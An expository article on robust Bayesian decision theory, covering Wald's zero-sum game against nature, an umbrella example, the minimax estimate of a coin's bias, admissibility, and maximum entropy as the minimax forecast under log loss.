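# Robust Bayesian belief as a zero-sum game against nature

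## Decisions under an unknown distribution as a game against nature

Robust Bayesian decision theory is the study of how to choose an action, or state a forecast, when the evidence narrows the probabilities of the possible outcomes without fixing them. An ordinary Bayesian uses one probability distribution and picks the action with the smallest expected loss under it. A robust Bayesian considers every distribution consistent with the evidence and looks for an action that does tolerably well under all of them. Between 1939 and 1950, the statistician Abraham Wald framed this problem as a game in which a second player, nature, picks the distribution and gains whatever the decision maker loses. The decision maker chooses the action that minimizes the largest expected loss nature can cause.

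The usual complaint, that someone who treats a decision as a game against nature worries too much about the least likely disasters, is fair in some problems. In others, it rests on a mistake about nature's best move. A very small example shows the difference.

### An umbrella and an unknown chance of rain

Leonard Savage, who reviewed Wald's theory for statisticians in 1951, explained it with the question of whether to carry an umbrella, as Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, recounts. Suppose there are two outcomes, rain and dry, and two actions, with these losses (a loss is a number for how bad an action turns out to be, given the outcome):

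| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 1 | 2 |
| Leave it at home | 5 | 0 |

The expected loss of an action is its average loss, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. If the chance of rain is p, taking the umbrella has expected loss 1 × p + 2 × (1 − p) = 2 − p, and leaving it has expected loss 5p. A Bayes act is an action with the smallest expected loss under a given distribution. Leaving the umbrella is therefore the Bayes act when p is below 1/3, and taking it is when p is above 1/3. At p = 1/3, both actions have expected loss 5/3, so both are Bayes acts.

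When p is unknown, Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, suppose that the decision maker knows only that the true distribution belongs to some family Γ, the allowed set. Nature selects a distribution P from Γ, and the decision maker selects an action a. The decision maker loses the expected loss L(P, a) and nature gains the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. A robust Bayes act, or Γ-minimax act, minimizes the largest expected loss over Γ. It reduces to the Bayes act when Γ holds a single distribution and to Wald's original minimax rule when Γ holds every distribution. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, therefore present the Γ version as more general than Wald's.

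We first place no limit on p. Taking the umbrella leads to a loss of at most 2, which occurs on a dry day, while leaving it can lead to a loss of 5. Someone with only these two options would therefore take it, guaranteeing an expected loss of no more than 2.

The decision maker can lower the worst-case expected loss by randomizing. Let q be the probability of taking the umbrella. The expected loss is q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q if it rains and 2q if it stays dry. Raising q lowers the loss in rain and raises the loss in dry weather, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at q = 5/6, where both are 5/3. The decision maker could roll a die and leave the umbrella behind only on a six. The expected loss is then 5/3 for every probability of rain p. Statisticians call an act with this property an equalizer.

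Nature's side of the problem needs a different calculation. Against a decision maker who knew p and responded well, nature would collect the smaller of 2 − p and 5p. That quantity climbs along 5p until p reaches 1/3 and then falls along 2 − p, so nature's best choice is a one-in-three chance of rain, and it yields 5/3 again. This is the least favourable distribution. (Grünwald and Dawid call the smallest achievable expected loss, as a function of the distribution, a generalized entropy; for one particular loss it is Shannon's entropy.)

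The least favourable distribution alone does not determine what the decision maker should do. At p = 1/3 the two actions have equal expected loss, so every mixture of them is a Bayes act. This includes never carrying an umbrella, which has an expected loss of 5 if rain is certain. Only the mixture with q = 5/6 also prevents nature from gaining by moving away from p = 1/3.

### Who moves first

The two calculations correspond to two orders of play, which Kempthorne (2016), in *Minimax Procedures*, distinguishes by who knows what. In the first order nature commits to a distribution and the decision maker responds to it. Nature then obtains the maximin, or lower value: the largest, over distributions, of the smallest expected loss. In the second order the decision maker commits to a rule and nature responds to that, which gives the minimax, or upper value: the smallest, over rules, of the largest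 expected loss. The lower value can never exceed the upper one:

max over P of min over a of L(P, a) ≤ min over a of max over P of L(P, a).

The proof starts with any distribution P and any action b. The smallest expected loss under P is at most L(P, b), because b is one of the available actions. Taking the largest value over P on both sides preserves the inequality. This holds for every b, including the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Informally, a player is never worse off for knowing the other's choice before replying.

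With two plain actions and no die, the umbrella game has a lower value of 5/3 and an upper value of 2, so the order of play matters. Adding the die reduces the upper value to 5/3. When the lower and upper values are equal, as they are here, that number is called the value of the game.

The pair "rain with probability 1/3, umbrella with probability 5/6" is a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by changing their choice alone. Grünwald and Dawid prove that finding such a pair solves both players' problems. Let V be the expected loss at the saddle point. The decision maker's act in this pair has an expected loss of at most V under every allowed distribution. No other act can guarantee a lower expected loss, because every act has an expected loss of at least V under nature's distribution in the pair. The decision maker's act is therefore both a robust Bayes act and a Bayes act against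 nature's distribution, and nature's distribution is least favourable.

Saddle points do not always exist, but John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has one if the players may randomize. This minimax theorem is the foundation of the subject. Grünwald and Dawid use a variant for restricted sets of distributions. If there are finitely many outcomes, the losses are bounded and Γ is closed and convex, then the game has a value and a least favourable distribution exists. If there are also finitely many actions to mix between, a robust Bayes act exists too.

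Convex means that Γ contains every mixture of its members. The umbrella example shows why this matters. Suppose nature could choose only certain rain or certain dryness. A decision maker who saw nature's choice could keep the expected loss to at most 1, but one who did not see it could not guarantee less than 5/3. Adding the mixtures closes this gap by raising the first value to 5/3. It does not change the problem for the decision maker who cannot see nature's choice, because the expected loss under a mixture is an average of expected losses that the decision maker already had to guard against.

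### From von Neumann to Wald

Wald trained as a geometer in Vienna and came to statistics late. He left Austria after the Nazi takeover of 1938 and joined Columbia University. His 1939 paper put estimation and hypothesis testing in one framework. Each decision has a loss under each possible true distribution, and a procedure's expected loss is its "risk". When no prior probabilities are available, a reasonable procedure is one that minimizes the maximum risk. The paper already includes the least favourable distribution.

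Harold Freeman, once a student of Wald's, reported in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008) that opinions differ over how much of this Wald owed to von Neumann's 1928 paper. Giocoli adds that Wald knew von Neumann's work well before leaving Europe. Wald made the game explicit only in 1945, when he described statistical inference as a zero-sum game between an experimenter and nature, a year after von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Schneeweiss (2005), in *Abraham Wald*, judges that the book influenced the final shape of Wald's theory but that the theory's main ideas were in place by 1939.

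Wald's players have more options than those in the umbrella example. Nature picks an unknown parameter, such as the bias of a coin. The statistician picks a decision function, a rule that assigns an action to every possible set of data. (With no data, a decision function is simply an action.) If nature randomizes over parameters, the resulting distribution is what a Bayesian would call a prior. Wald did not believe that a meaningful prior always exists, but he found priors indispensable as a mathematical device. Schneeweiss explains that, under suitable conditions, the minimax procedure is a Bayes procedure against the least favourable prior. Lyapunov notes in *Statistical game* that the maximin is often easier to find than the minimax, and that knowing it makes the optimal randomized rule easier to find too.

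Proofs that minimax solutions exist took longer. Wald's first general theory required the set of possible distributions to be compact (for a set described by finitely many numbers, this means bounded and containing its own boundary), and even the family of all normal distributions with unit variance is not compact. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1949) used new theorems on zero-sum games to show that minimax solutions exist under much weaker conditions, which most statistical problems then in the literature satisfy. He published a book with the same title in 1950. In *Games Against Nature*, Milnor (1951) used axioms to examine rival criteria for playing games of this kind.

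### Putting limits on the rain

Complete ignorance about the weather is rare. Suppose a forecaster whom the decision maker trusts puts the chance of rain between 0.5 and 0.8. Taking the umbrella then has an expected loss between 1.2 and 1.5, and leaving it has one between 2.5 and 4. Taking it is better under every allowed distribution, so the decision maker takes it without rolling the die. Nature's best choice is 0.5, the lowest allowed chance of rain, because the expected loss from taking the umbrella falls as rain becomes more likely.

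Suppose instead that the chance of rain is at most 0.1. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected loss of at most 0.5, and taking it has an expected loss of at least 1.9. The robust Bayes act is to leave it at home, as almost anyone would. A soaking is still possible, with a loss of 5, but nature cannot choose a probability of rain above 0.1.

| Allowed chance of rain | Robust Bayes act | Least favourable chance | Largest expected loss |
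|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Take with probability 5/6 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Take | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 to 0.1 | Leave | 0.1 | 0.5 |

In the second and third rows the whole allowed set lies on one side of 1/3, so the robust Bayes act is the ordinary Bayes act for every distribution in the set. The odd behaviour with the die appears only when the set extends to both sides of 1/3 and the evidence therefore does not settle which action is better. A range of 0.2 to 0.6 gives the same act and the same 5/3 as no information at all, which is a little uncomfortable because that range is surely worth knowing.

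The least favourable distribution is the one under which even the best act has the highest expected loss, and it need not make the worst outcome likely. In the table, the worst outcome is the soaking, but someone who knows that rain is certain takes the umbrella and loses only 1. A one-in-three chance of rain leads to a higher expected loss, even for someone who knows the probability.

This is clearer if the loss from a soaking is 20 instead of 5, again with no limit on p. The expected losses now cross where 2 − p = 20p, at p = 2/21, so the least favourable chance of rain falls from a third to under a tenth. Yet the decision maker becomes more careful, because the robust Bayes act is now to take the umbrella 20 times in 21. It would be a mistake to read 2/21 as an estimate of how often it rains, since the number depends on the loss from getting wet as well as on what is known about the weather.

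### What kind of adversary nature is

In a passage of his 1950 book that Giocoli quotes, Wald wrote that "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, but that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who does not know nature's choice to behave as if it did. The opponent is a way of computing an act's largest expected loss over the allowed set of distributions. If that maximum is 5/3 and the true distribution is in the set, then the act's expected loss under the true distribution is at most 5/3, whether or not nature is hostile.

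The proviso matters because a person who leaves the umbrella at home believing the chance of rain is at most 0.1, when it is really 0.4, has an expected loss of 2, four times the supposed ceiling. The guarantee can also mean accepting a larger expected loss than a correct guess would give. The die roller's expected loss is 5/3 in every climate, while someone who guessed that rain was rare, and was right with a true chance of 0.05, would have an expected loss of 0.25. Savage thought the rule ultra-pessimistic when a statistician applies it to raw losses, and preferred to apply it to regret, the loss beyond that of the best action for the true state. Grünwald and Dawid take no position on whether anyone ought to follow the rule.

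Their basic game does make one substantive assumption about the opponent, that "Nature takes no account of the action chosen". Both players move at once. Even if nature knows that the decision maker will roll a die to decide about the umbrella, it cannot push the expected loss above 5/3. But if nature could see the decision maker's choice before setting the weather, it would send a dry day whenever the umbrella went out and rain whenever it stayed in, and the die roller would lose 5/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 5 = 2.5 on average. Against that opponent, the decision maker does best to take the umbrella every time instead of randomizing, for a loss of 2.

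## Wald's minimax estimate of a coin's bias

In the umbrella decision, the decision maker had no data. Wald's theory also covers decisions made after seeing data, and the standard small example is estimating a coin's unknown probability p of heads. The decision maker tosses the coin n times, counts X heads and estimates p. The loss is the squared error, so an estimate of 0.6 for a fair coin has a loss of 0.01. Nature chooses p, or a prior distribution over p, and can use any prior on the numbers from 0 to 1. The criterion is Wald's, but Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, attributes the example to the statistician Herman Rubin. Hodges and Lehmann (1950) published it in *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation*.

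The obvious estimate is the observed frequency, X/n. It is right on average, so its risk (its expected loss for a given p) is its variance, p(1 − p)/n. This is zero for a two-headed coin and largest for a fair one, at 1/(4n). To lower this maximum, a rule has to do better on nearly fair coins, but it can do worse on the others. Moving every estimate part of the way towards 1/2 does this.

### How far to pull the estimate

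Suppose the decision maker adds a imaginary heads and b imaginary tails to the record and states (X + a)/(n + a + b). A Bayesian whose prior is the Beta(a, b) distribution, with density proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1), would give the same answer. It is the mean of p after the tosses, and under squared error the mean is the Bayes act. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, finds the risk by adding the variance of the estimate to the square of its average error:

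risk = [n p(1 − p) + (a − (a + b)p)²] / (n + a + b)².

Multiplied out, the numerator is

a² + [n − 2a(a + b)] p + [(a + b)² − n] p².

The risk is the same for every p if both square brackets are zero. The second bracket requires a + b = √n, and the first then requires a = √n/2, so b = √n/2 as well. The estimate is

(X + √n/2) / (n + √n),

and its risk is (n/4)/(n + √n)², which simplifies to 1/(4(1 + √n)²).

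You can check this by hand for a single toss. With n = 1 the rule adds half a head and half a tail, so the estimate is 3/4 after heads and 1/4 after tails. Its expected loss is p(3/4 − p)² + (1 − p)(1/4 − p)², which simplifies to 1/16 for every p. Using the frequency of heads as the estimate instead would give 1 or 0, with an expected loss of p(1 − p), which reaches 1/4 for a fair coin.

Unlike the umbrella decision, estimating the coin's bias doesn't require randomizing. Squared error is a convex loss, meaning that the loss from the average of two estimates is never greater than the expected loss from choosing between them at random. Hodges and Lehmann showed that, for any convex loss, the decision maker can ignore randomized estimates.

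### Why a Bayes rule with constant risk is minimax

Constant risk alone does not make a rule minimax. Someone with 100 tosses could ignore 99 of them and apply the one-toss rule to the remaining one. The risk would be 1/16 for every p, about thirty times the risk of the rule above using all 100 tosses. The rule above is minimax because it has constant risk and is also a Bayes rule.

Let π be the Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior and c the constant risk of its Bayes rule. The rule and π form a saddle point, as in the umbrella game. Nature cannot raise the rule's average risk above c by choosing another prior, because the risk is constant, and the decision maker cannot lower the average risk under π by choosing another rule, because this one is Bayes. The rule is therefore minimax and π is least favourable. No other rule is minimax, because the posterior mean is the only Bayes act under squared error.

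Nature gains by keeping p close to 1/2, because fair coins produce the noisiest frequencies. But if the coin were fair every time, the decision maker would answer 1/2 without looking at the tosses and lose nothing. Nature therefore has to make π wide enough that the decision maker needs the data. More tosses make the data more accurate, so a narrower π is enough. The standard deviation of π is 1/(2√(1 + √n)), which is 0.15 for 100 tosses and 0.05 for 10,000.

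### Comparison with the observed frequency

For n = 100, the minimax estimate is (X + 5)/110. Sixty heads give an estimate of 0.591 instead of the observed frequency of 0.6, and zero heads give 0.045 instead of 0. The minimax estimate's largest risk is 1/484, or 0.00207, about 17% lower than the frequency's largest risk of 0.00250.

The frequency has lower risk than the minimax estimate when p(1 − p)/100 is below 1/484, which happens when p is below about 0.29 or above about 0.71. At p = 0.1 its risk is 0.0009, less than half the minimax risk, and at p = 0.01 its risk is about a twentieth of the minimax risk.

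The minimax rule becomes less attractive relative to the observed frequency as the number of tosses n grows. The largest risk of the frequency is (1 + 1/√n)² times the minimax risk, a ratio that approaches 1, and the range of p in which the minimax rule has lower risk shrinks toward 1/2.

| Planned tosses | Minimax risk | Largest risk of the frequency | Minimax rule better for p between | Least favourable prior |
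|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0278 | 0.0625 | 0.13 and 0.87 | Beta(1, 1), uniform |
| 100 | 0.00207 | 0.00250 | 0.29 and 0.71 | Beta(5, 5) |
| 10,000 | 0.0000245 | 0.0000250 | 0.43 and 0.57 | Beta(50, 50) |

The minimax rule looks like a good idea with four tosses, but with 10,000 it lowers the worst-case risk by only 2% and has a higher risk for every coin that is more than slightly biased.

Savage considered 100,000 tosses, for which the frequency is only 0.64% worse at p = 1/2 and is better once p is 0.04 away from 1/2. He calculated that a person who gives less than 0.84 probability to p being between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer the frequency. Few people who need 100,000 observations to estimate a proportion are that sure of it beforehand. Savage concluded that the minimax rule is "at best a rule of thumb". His usual remedy, replacing loss by regret, makes no difference here, because someone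 who knew p would state it and lose nothing, so the squared error is already the regret.

How much this matters depends on what p stands for. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) applies the rule to genetics, where p is the frequency of one variant of a gene in a population. Each person carries two copies of the gene, so 50 people supply 100 draws. If none of them has the variant, the minimax estimate of its frequency is still 5/110, or 4.5%. That is too high for a rare variant, and geneticists know in advance that many variants are rare.

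In related problems, the minimax rule can lose more accuracy away from the worst case. *Estimating the bias of a noisy coin* (2012) treats a coin whose results reach the observer with errors, and measures loss by entropy instead of squared error. The coins that are hardest to estimate have p near 1/√N, where N is the number of tosses. The minimax rule pulls its estimates strongly towards that value, which lowers the maximum risk slightly. But at larger values of p, its risk shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N, while other rules achieve 1/N.

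The trade-off also depends on how the decision maker scores errors. Suppose the loss is the squared error divided by p(1 − p), so that a given error counts for more when p is near 0 or 1. The risk of the frequency is then 1/n for every p. Hoff notes that the frequency is also the Bayes rule for a uniform prior under this loss, so by the argument above it is minimax. The former minimax rule has unbounded risk, because as p approaches 0 its average squared error does not approach zero but the divisor does. *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* (2026) shows that every estimate of the form (X + a)/(n + a + b), with fixed positive a and b, has an infinite worst-case risk under this loss.

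### Admissible rules and the complete class theorem

Neither rule has lower risk than the other for every p. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one p. A rule is inadmissible if some other rule dominates it, and admissible otherwise. For example, the frequency of heads in the first 50 of 100 tosses is inadmissible, because the frequency in all 100 has half the risk for every p except 0 and 1, where both risks are zero.

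The minimax estimate is admissible. A rule that dominated it would have an average risk under π no higher than c, so it would also be a Bayes rule for π, and π has only one. The frequency is admissible too. It is the only Bayes rule for the uniform prior when the loss is divided by p(1 − p), and this division does not change which of two rules has the lower risk at a given p.

Admissibility is a weak requirement. The rule of answering 0.3 whatever the coin does is admissible, because its risk is zero if p is 0.3 and no other rule can match that. Hoff illustrates this with rules that mix the frequency with an arbitrary fixed guess, all of which are admissible.

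Wald's complete class theorem connects admissible rules to priors. Under suitable conditions, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of such rules. The reasoning is easiest to follow when there are only two possible coins:

1. Plot each rule as a point, with its risk for the first coin on one axis and its risk for the second on the other.
2. Randomizing between two rules gives every point on the line between them, so the set of all achievable points is convex.
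3. If a rule is admissible, no achievable point lies below it or to its left without being worse on the other axis. A straight line through its point then has the whole set on or above it.
4. The slope of that line supplies two weights, neither of them negative, for which the rule has the smallest weighted average risk. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a prior, and the rule is a Bayes rule for it.

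With infinitely many possible coins, the argument may need limits of Bayes rules. The frequency X/n is one such limit, since (X + a)/(n + 2a) approaches it as a shrinks towards zero. Kudo's *Bayes Class and Wald Class* distinguishes Bayes rules in the strict sense from the larger classes that statisticians obtain by adding limits or weakening the definition, and cites a theorem of Wald and Lucien Le Cam on how these classes relate.

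The theorem is awkward for a statistician who rejects priors, because anyone who refuses to use dominated rules ends up with a rule that some Bayesian, or a sequence of Bayesians, would also have chosen. Savage wrote in his 1971 preface that the study of admissibility leads "almost inexorably" to personal probabilities. *The Objective Bayesian Programme*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the theorem, read loosely, contains the whole philosophical case for Bayesianism.

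That seems too strong. The theorem supplies a prior for each admissible rule but gives no reason to think the prior is a good one. For example, a person who always answers 0.3 is a Bayesian who was certain from the start that the bias was 0.3.

### The least favourable prior as a belief

For 100 planned tosses, the Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior gives a 95% probability that p lies between about 0.21 and 0.79. For 10,000 tosses, the range is about 0.40 to 0.60. This is not a silly opinion about a coin from someone's pocket, and is arguably too spread out, but it would be a very strange opinion about the share of patients who will react badly to a drug.

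The dependence on n is harder to defend. Suppose two people watch the same coin come up heads 70 times in 100 tosses. One had planned to stop there, so she started from Beta(5, 5) and now estimates p at 75/110, or 0.68. The other plans 10,000 tosses, so he started from Beta(50, 50) and now has a mean of 120/200, or 0.60. Their estimates differ only because they planned different numbers of tosses, even though they have seen the same tosses and know the same things about the coin.

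A Bayesian objects that this violates the likelihood principle, according to which data bear on p only through the probability that each value of p gives them. *The Objective Bayesian Programme* raises this objection to least favourable priors in general, since they usually depend on when the experimenter intends to stop. In a discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference*, the statistician Peter Armitage thought it "quite clear" that posterior probabilities do not depend on a stopping rule. That is true for a fixed prior, and the minimax posterior can depend on the stopping rule only because the prior changes with the experimenter's plan.

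People sometimes let the size of an experiment influence their priors. Another speaker in the same volume suggested that someone expecting up to a thousand tosses might settle for a roughly uniform distribution over a narrow range around 1/2. That choice is a judgement about how much detail the prior needs, whereas nature's prior in the game changes with the number of tosses because a different prior becomes the worst one for the statistician.

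More than one prior can be least favourable. Hoff points out that the Bayes estimates depend only on the first n + 1 moments of the prior (the averages of p, p², ..., pⁿ⁺¹). For a single toss, the formula gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), a common default known as Jeffreys's prior. But a bag containing equal numbers of two kinds of coin, with p of about 0.15 and 0.85, has the same first two moments, so it leads to the same estimates and is also least favourable. The two priors express incompatible beliefs, since the first spreads p over the whole range from 0 to 1 and the second allows only two values.

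A frequentist can accept all of this and reply that nobody was supposed to believe the prior. Wald, too, treated it only as a device for finding the rule. *Sharp Minimax Theory for Randomized Experiments* (2026) still uses it this way, searching by computer for the prior with the highest Bayes risk and then deriving the minimax estimator from it.

The reply addresses the case of the two people with the coin, because the prior for 10,000 tosses is meant for producing an estimate after 10,000 tosses, and the second person should not have used it after 100. The reply does not address Savage's complaint, which is about the risks themselves. Even without considering priors, a statistician can look at the table and question why a 2% improvement near p = 1/2 should outweigh much larger losses almost everywhere else.

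### Trusting a prior up to a limit

Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, proposed a compromise between the minimax and Bayes rules. The decision maker sets a cap somewhat above the minimax risk. Among the rules whose largest risk does not exceed the cap, the decision maker picks the one with the smallest average risk under a prior guessed from experience. This gives the minimax rule if the cap equals the minimax risk, and the ordinary Bayes rule if there is no cap.

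For 100 tosses, a natural cap is 0.0025, the largest risk of the frequency. Someone whose guess is the uniform prior would choose (X + 1)/102. Its largest risk is 0.00240, below the cap, so this person can follow the guess completely. Its average risk under the uniform prior is 0.00163, compared with 0.00167 for the frequency and 0.00207 for the minimax rule.

The Bayes rule for a bolder guess can exceed the cap on risk. Suppose experience suggests that p is about 0.05, and the decision maker uses a Beta(1, 19) prior. The Bayes rule is then (X + 1)/120. Its risk at p = 0.05 is 0.00033, compared with 0.00048 for the frequency, but its risk at p = 1 is 0.025, ten times the cap. To stay within the cap, the decision maker has to give up some of the gain at small p to reduce the risk at large p.

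This compromise is also a game against nature, but nature has fewer priors to choose from. Each allowed prior gives weight 1 − ε to the guess and weight ε to an arbitrary distribution. The largest average risk nature can cause is then (1 − ε) times the average risk under the guess plus ε times the largest risk over all p. A rule that minimizes this sum has the smallest average risk under the guess among all rules whose largest risk is no higher than its own, so it is Hodges and Lehmann's rule for a cap at that level. The original game ignored experience, but here a small ε keeps nature's prior close to what experience suggests.

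The theory does not determine how high the cap should be. Jacob Wolfowitz made a related suggestion, that a person might disregard some small loss of income. Savage objected that the choice of that amount would be "not only personal, but ill defined as well". The cap is at least well defined, since the decision maker can calculate this risk before the first toss, but it is still a personal choice, as is the guessed prior.

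## Maximum entropy as the cautious forecast for a die with a known average

The least favourable prior for the coin changed with the planned number of tosses, so it was hard to accept as an opinion about the coin. A different game leads to the maximum-entropy distribution, which many people already accepted for other reasons. The physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced the principle of maximum entropy in 1957 and later illustrated it with a die. A fair die averages 3.5 spots per throw, but suppose a forecaster knows only that this one averages 4.5. What probability should the forecaster give each face on the next throw?

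The allowed set Γ contains every distribution on the six faces with an expected value of 4.5. One member gives 4 and 5 probability 0.5 each, and another gives 1 probability 0.3 and 6 probability 0.7. Jaynes's principle selects the member with the highest Shannon entropy. Under one particular loss, that member is also the robust Bayes act.

### Log loss and Shannon entropy

The decision maker states a probability q(x) for each face x and suffers the log loss −ln q(x) when face x comes up. The loss is 0.69 if q(x) is 1/2, 1.79 if it is 1/6, 4.61 if it is 1/100, and infinite if it is zero. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Logarithms to base 2 give the loss in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

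Someone who knows the true distribution P does best to state it. The expected loss of another forecast q exceeds that of P by the sum of p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] over the faces. Since ln t is never more than t − 1, this sum is never negative, and it is zero only if q and P agree. Its name is relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence. The smallest expected loss under P is therefore the loss from stating P itself,

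H(P) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

and this is Shannon entropy. It is zero for a die that always shows the same face and reaches its maximum, ln 6 or 1.792, for a fair die.

Log loss has a direct meaning in at least two practical problems, one of which is coding. A forecaster who has to transmit the throws in zeros and ones can use a code in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A codeword with k digits then corresponds to a forecast probability of 2^(−k), because the log loss of that forecast is k bits. One such code sends a 6 as 1, a 5 as 01, a 4 as 001, a 3 as 0001, a 2 as 00001 and a 1 as 00000. Face x takes 7 − x digits, except that a 1 takes only five. For every die with a mean of 4.5, the expected length is therefore at most 2.5 digits per throw, compared with 3 if all codewords had the same length.

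The other is betting. Suppose a bookmaker pays six times the stake on the winning face, and a gambler spreads all their money over the faces in the proportions q(x). If face x comes up, the gambler's money is multiplied by 6q(x). The logarithm of this factor is ln 6 minus the log loss, so the gambler maximizes long-run growth by minimizing expected log loss.

### Why the maximum entropy forecast has the best guarantee

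The maximum entropy distribution makes each face about 1.449 times as probable as the face with one spot fewer. This ratio is the one that brings the mean to 4.5, and the resulting probabilities match those that Jaynes gave:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |
| Log loss if it comes up | 2.912 | 2.541 | 2.170 | 1.799 | 1.428 | 1.057 |

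The losses in the bottom row fall by the same amount, 0.371, from each face to the next. Grünwald and Dawid build their proof on this regularity. For the die, it goes as follows:

1. The forecast has the exponential form p*(x) = exp(−3.283 + 0.371x), so its log loss on face x is 3.283 − 0.371x.
2. The expected value of this expression depends only on the mean of x. Under every distribution in Γ it is 3.283 − 0.371 × 4.5, or about 1.614 nats. The forecast is an equalizer.
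3. The distribution p* has a mean of 4.5 itself, so nature may choose it. The expected loss of p* under p* is its entropy, which must therefore be 1.614.
4. If nature does choose p*, any other forecast has an expected loss above 1.614, because stating the true distribution is the only best reply to it. No other forecast can match the guarantee.
5. The entropy of any distribution P in Γ is the smallest expected loss under P, so it cannot exceed the loss of p* under P, which is 1.614. Hence p* has the highest entropy in Γ.

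The forecast p* and nature's choice of the same distribution form a saddle point. The only Bayes act against p* is to forecast p* itself, so the least favourable distribution determines the decision maker's act, which it did not do in the umbrella game.

Comparing the maximum entropy forecast with three others shows how much its guarantee helps. The bell-shaped forecast assigns probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.13, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.24 to faces 1 through 6, so its mean is also 4.5.

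| Forecast | Expected loss if the die shows 4 or 5 equally often | Expected loss if it shows 1 with probability 0.3, otherwise 6 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 1.614 | 1.614 | 1.614 |
| Uniform | 1.792 | 1.792 | 1.792 |
| Bell-shaped | 1.279 | 2.173 | 2.173 |
| Half on 4, half on 5 | 0.693 | infinite | infinite |

The last forecast is excellent for one allowed die, but a single throw of any other face ruins it. The bell-shaped forecast is a more reasonable guess, and for many dice it has a lower expected loss than p*, so a forecaster who uses p* gives up that possible gain.

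The uniform forecast is also an equalizer, since it has the same loss on every face, but as with the one-toss rule for the coin, this does not make it optimal. According to *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (Topsøe, 1979), a forecast with constant expected loss over a convex allowed set is optimal if allowed distributions come arbitrarily close to it in relative entropy. The uniform forecast does not meet this condition, because its mean is 3.5 and every member of Γ is at least 0.178 nats away from it.

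Because of the equalizer property, a gambler who bets in the proportions p* has about 35 times the starting money after twenty throws that total 90, whatever the order or mix of faces. The same forecast is optimal if the forecaster knows only that the mean is at least 4.5, because its expected loss falls as the mean rises.

### Who found the result, and what it justifies

Topsøe proved the result in terms of codes. An observer of a physical system chooses a code, nature chooses a distribution consistent with how the system was prepared, and the observer's loss is the average code length. If the allowed distributions form a convex set and their entropies are bounded, the value of the game is the least upper bound of those entropies, and exactly one code is optimal for the observer. This holds even if the set isn't closed. For example, if the mean of the die must be strictly above 4.5, nature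 has no optimal move because it can approach p* but not choose it. The observer's best code is still the one that corresponds to p*.

E. Pfaffelhuber reached the game-theoretic view independently. Grünwald and Dawid trace the forecasting game with log loss to I. J. Good (1952), and for the link with entropy they also cite Peter Walley (1991) and Grünwald (1998). They remark that the result had attracted little attention. Harremoës and Topsøe (2001) regard the equilibrium of the coding game as more basic than maximum entropy, which deals only with distributions and leaves out the observer. *Why maximize entropy?* describes the idea informally, as a game played with God, and requires the player to pick a distribution that meets the constraints. Grünwald and Dawid let the forecaster state any probabilities, including the uniform ones, and the best forecast still has a mean of 4.5.

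Whether the theorem is a reason to maximize entropy depends on what one already thinks of guarding against the worst case. Grünwald and Dawid stay neutral. They say that people who accept the robust Bayes rule might see a justification here, but that minimax rules have their own problems and the known conflict between maximum entropy and Bayesian updating carries over to their theory. The theorem also applies only to log loss, and other losses generally lead to other cautious forecasts. Log loss is plainly the right choice for a gambler or a designer of codes, but a person who just wants a sensible opinion about the die needs some further argument.

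### Caution as a norm of belief

An older argument for maximum entropy relies on consistency requirements rather than losses. Its proponents list requirements that any method of inference should meet and offer proofs that only maximum entropy meets them. Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, defends the method this way, requiring for example that, if two systems are independent and information arrives about only one of them, including the other in the analysis should make no difference. Uffink (1997), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, reviews such arguments and finds that the uniqueness proofs contain errors or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. A wider family of rules, which maximize quantities called Rényi entropies, also satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements.

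Objective Bayesians such as the philosophers Jürgen Landes and Jon Williamson appeal to worst-case loss instead. On their view, degrees of belief should be probabilities, should agree with whatever the evidence establishes about physical probabilities, and should otherwise be suitably even-handed between the possibilities. They derive all three requirements from the aim of minimizing worst-case expected loss. Since a person may form beliefs before knowing how those beliefs will be used, the argument needs a default loss, and they argue that it should be log loss. One of their conditions is that losses on unrelated questions add up. For example, someone who gives probability 0.347 to a six and 1/2 to heads on a separate coin gives 0.174 to the pair, and the loss on the pair should be the sum of the two separate losses. If a loss depends only on the probability given to what happened, and falls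 as that probability rises, only a logarithm turns products into sums in this way.

This is a good argument for using maximum entropy as a default. It is less useful to someone who knows what the forecast is for, since that person can use the actual loss function.

Richard Pettigrew defends a simpler case, the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence separates them. He judges a belief by how inaccurate it could turn out to be. For an unknown die with no information about its mean, the uniform forecast has a log loss of 1.792 whichever face comes up. Any other forecast gives some face a probability below 1/6 and does worse if that face comes up. Pettigrew calls the attitude behind this argument "cognitive conservatism".

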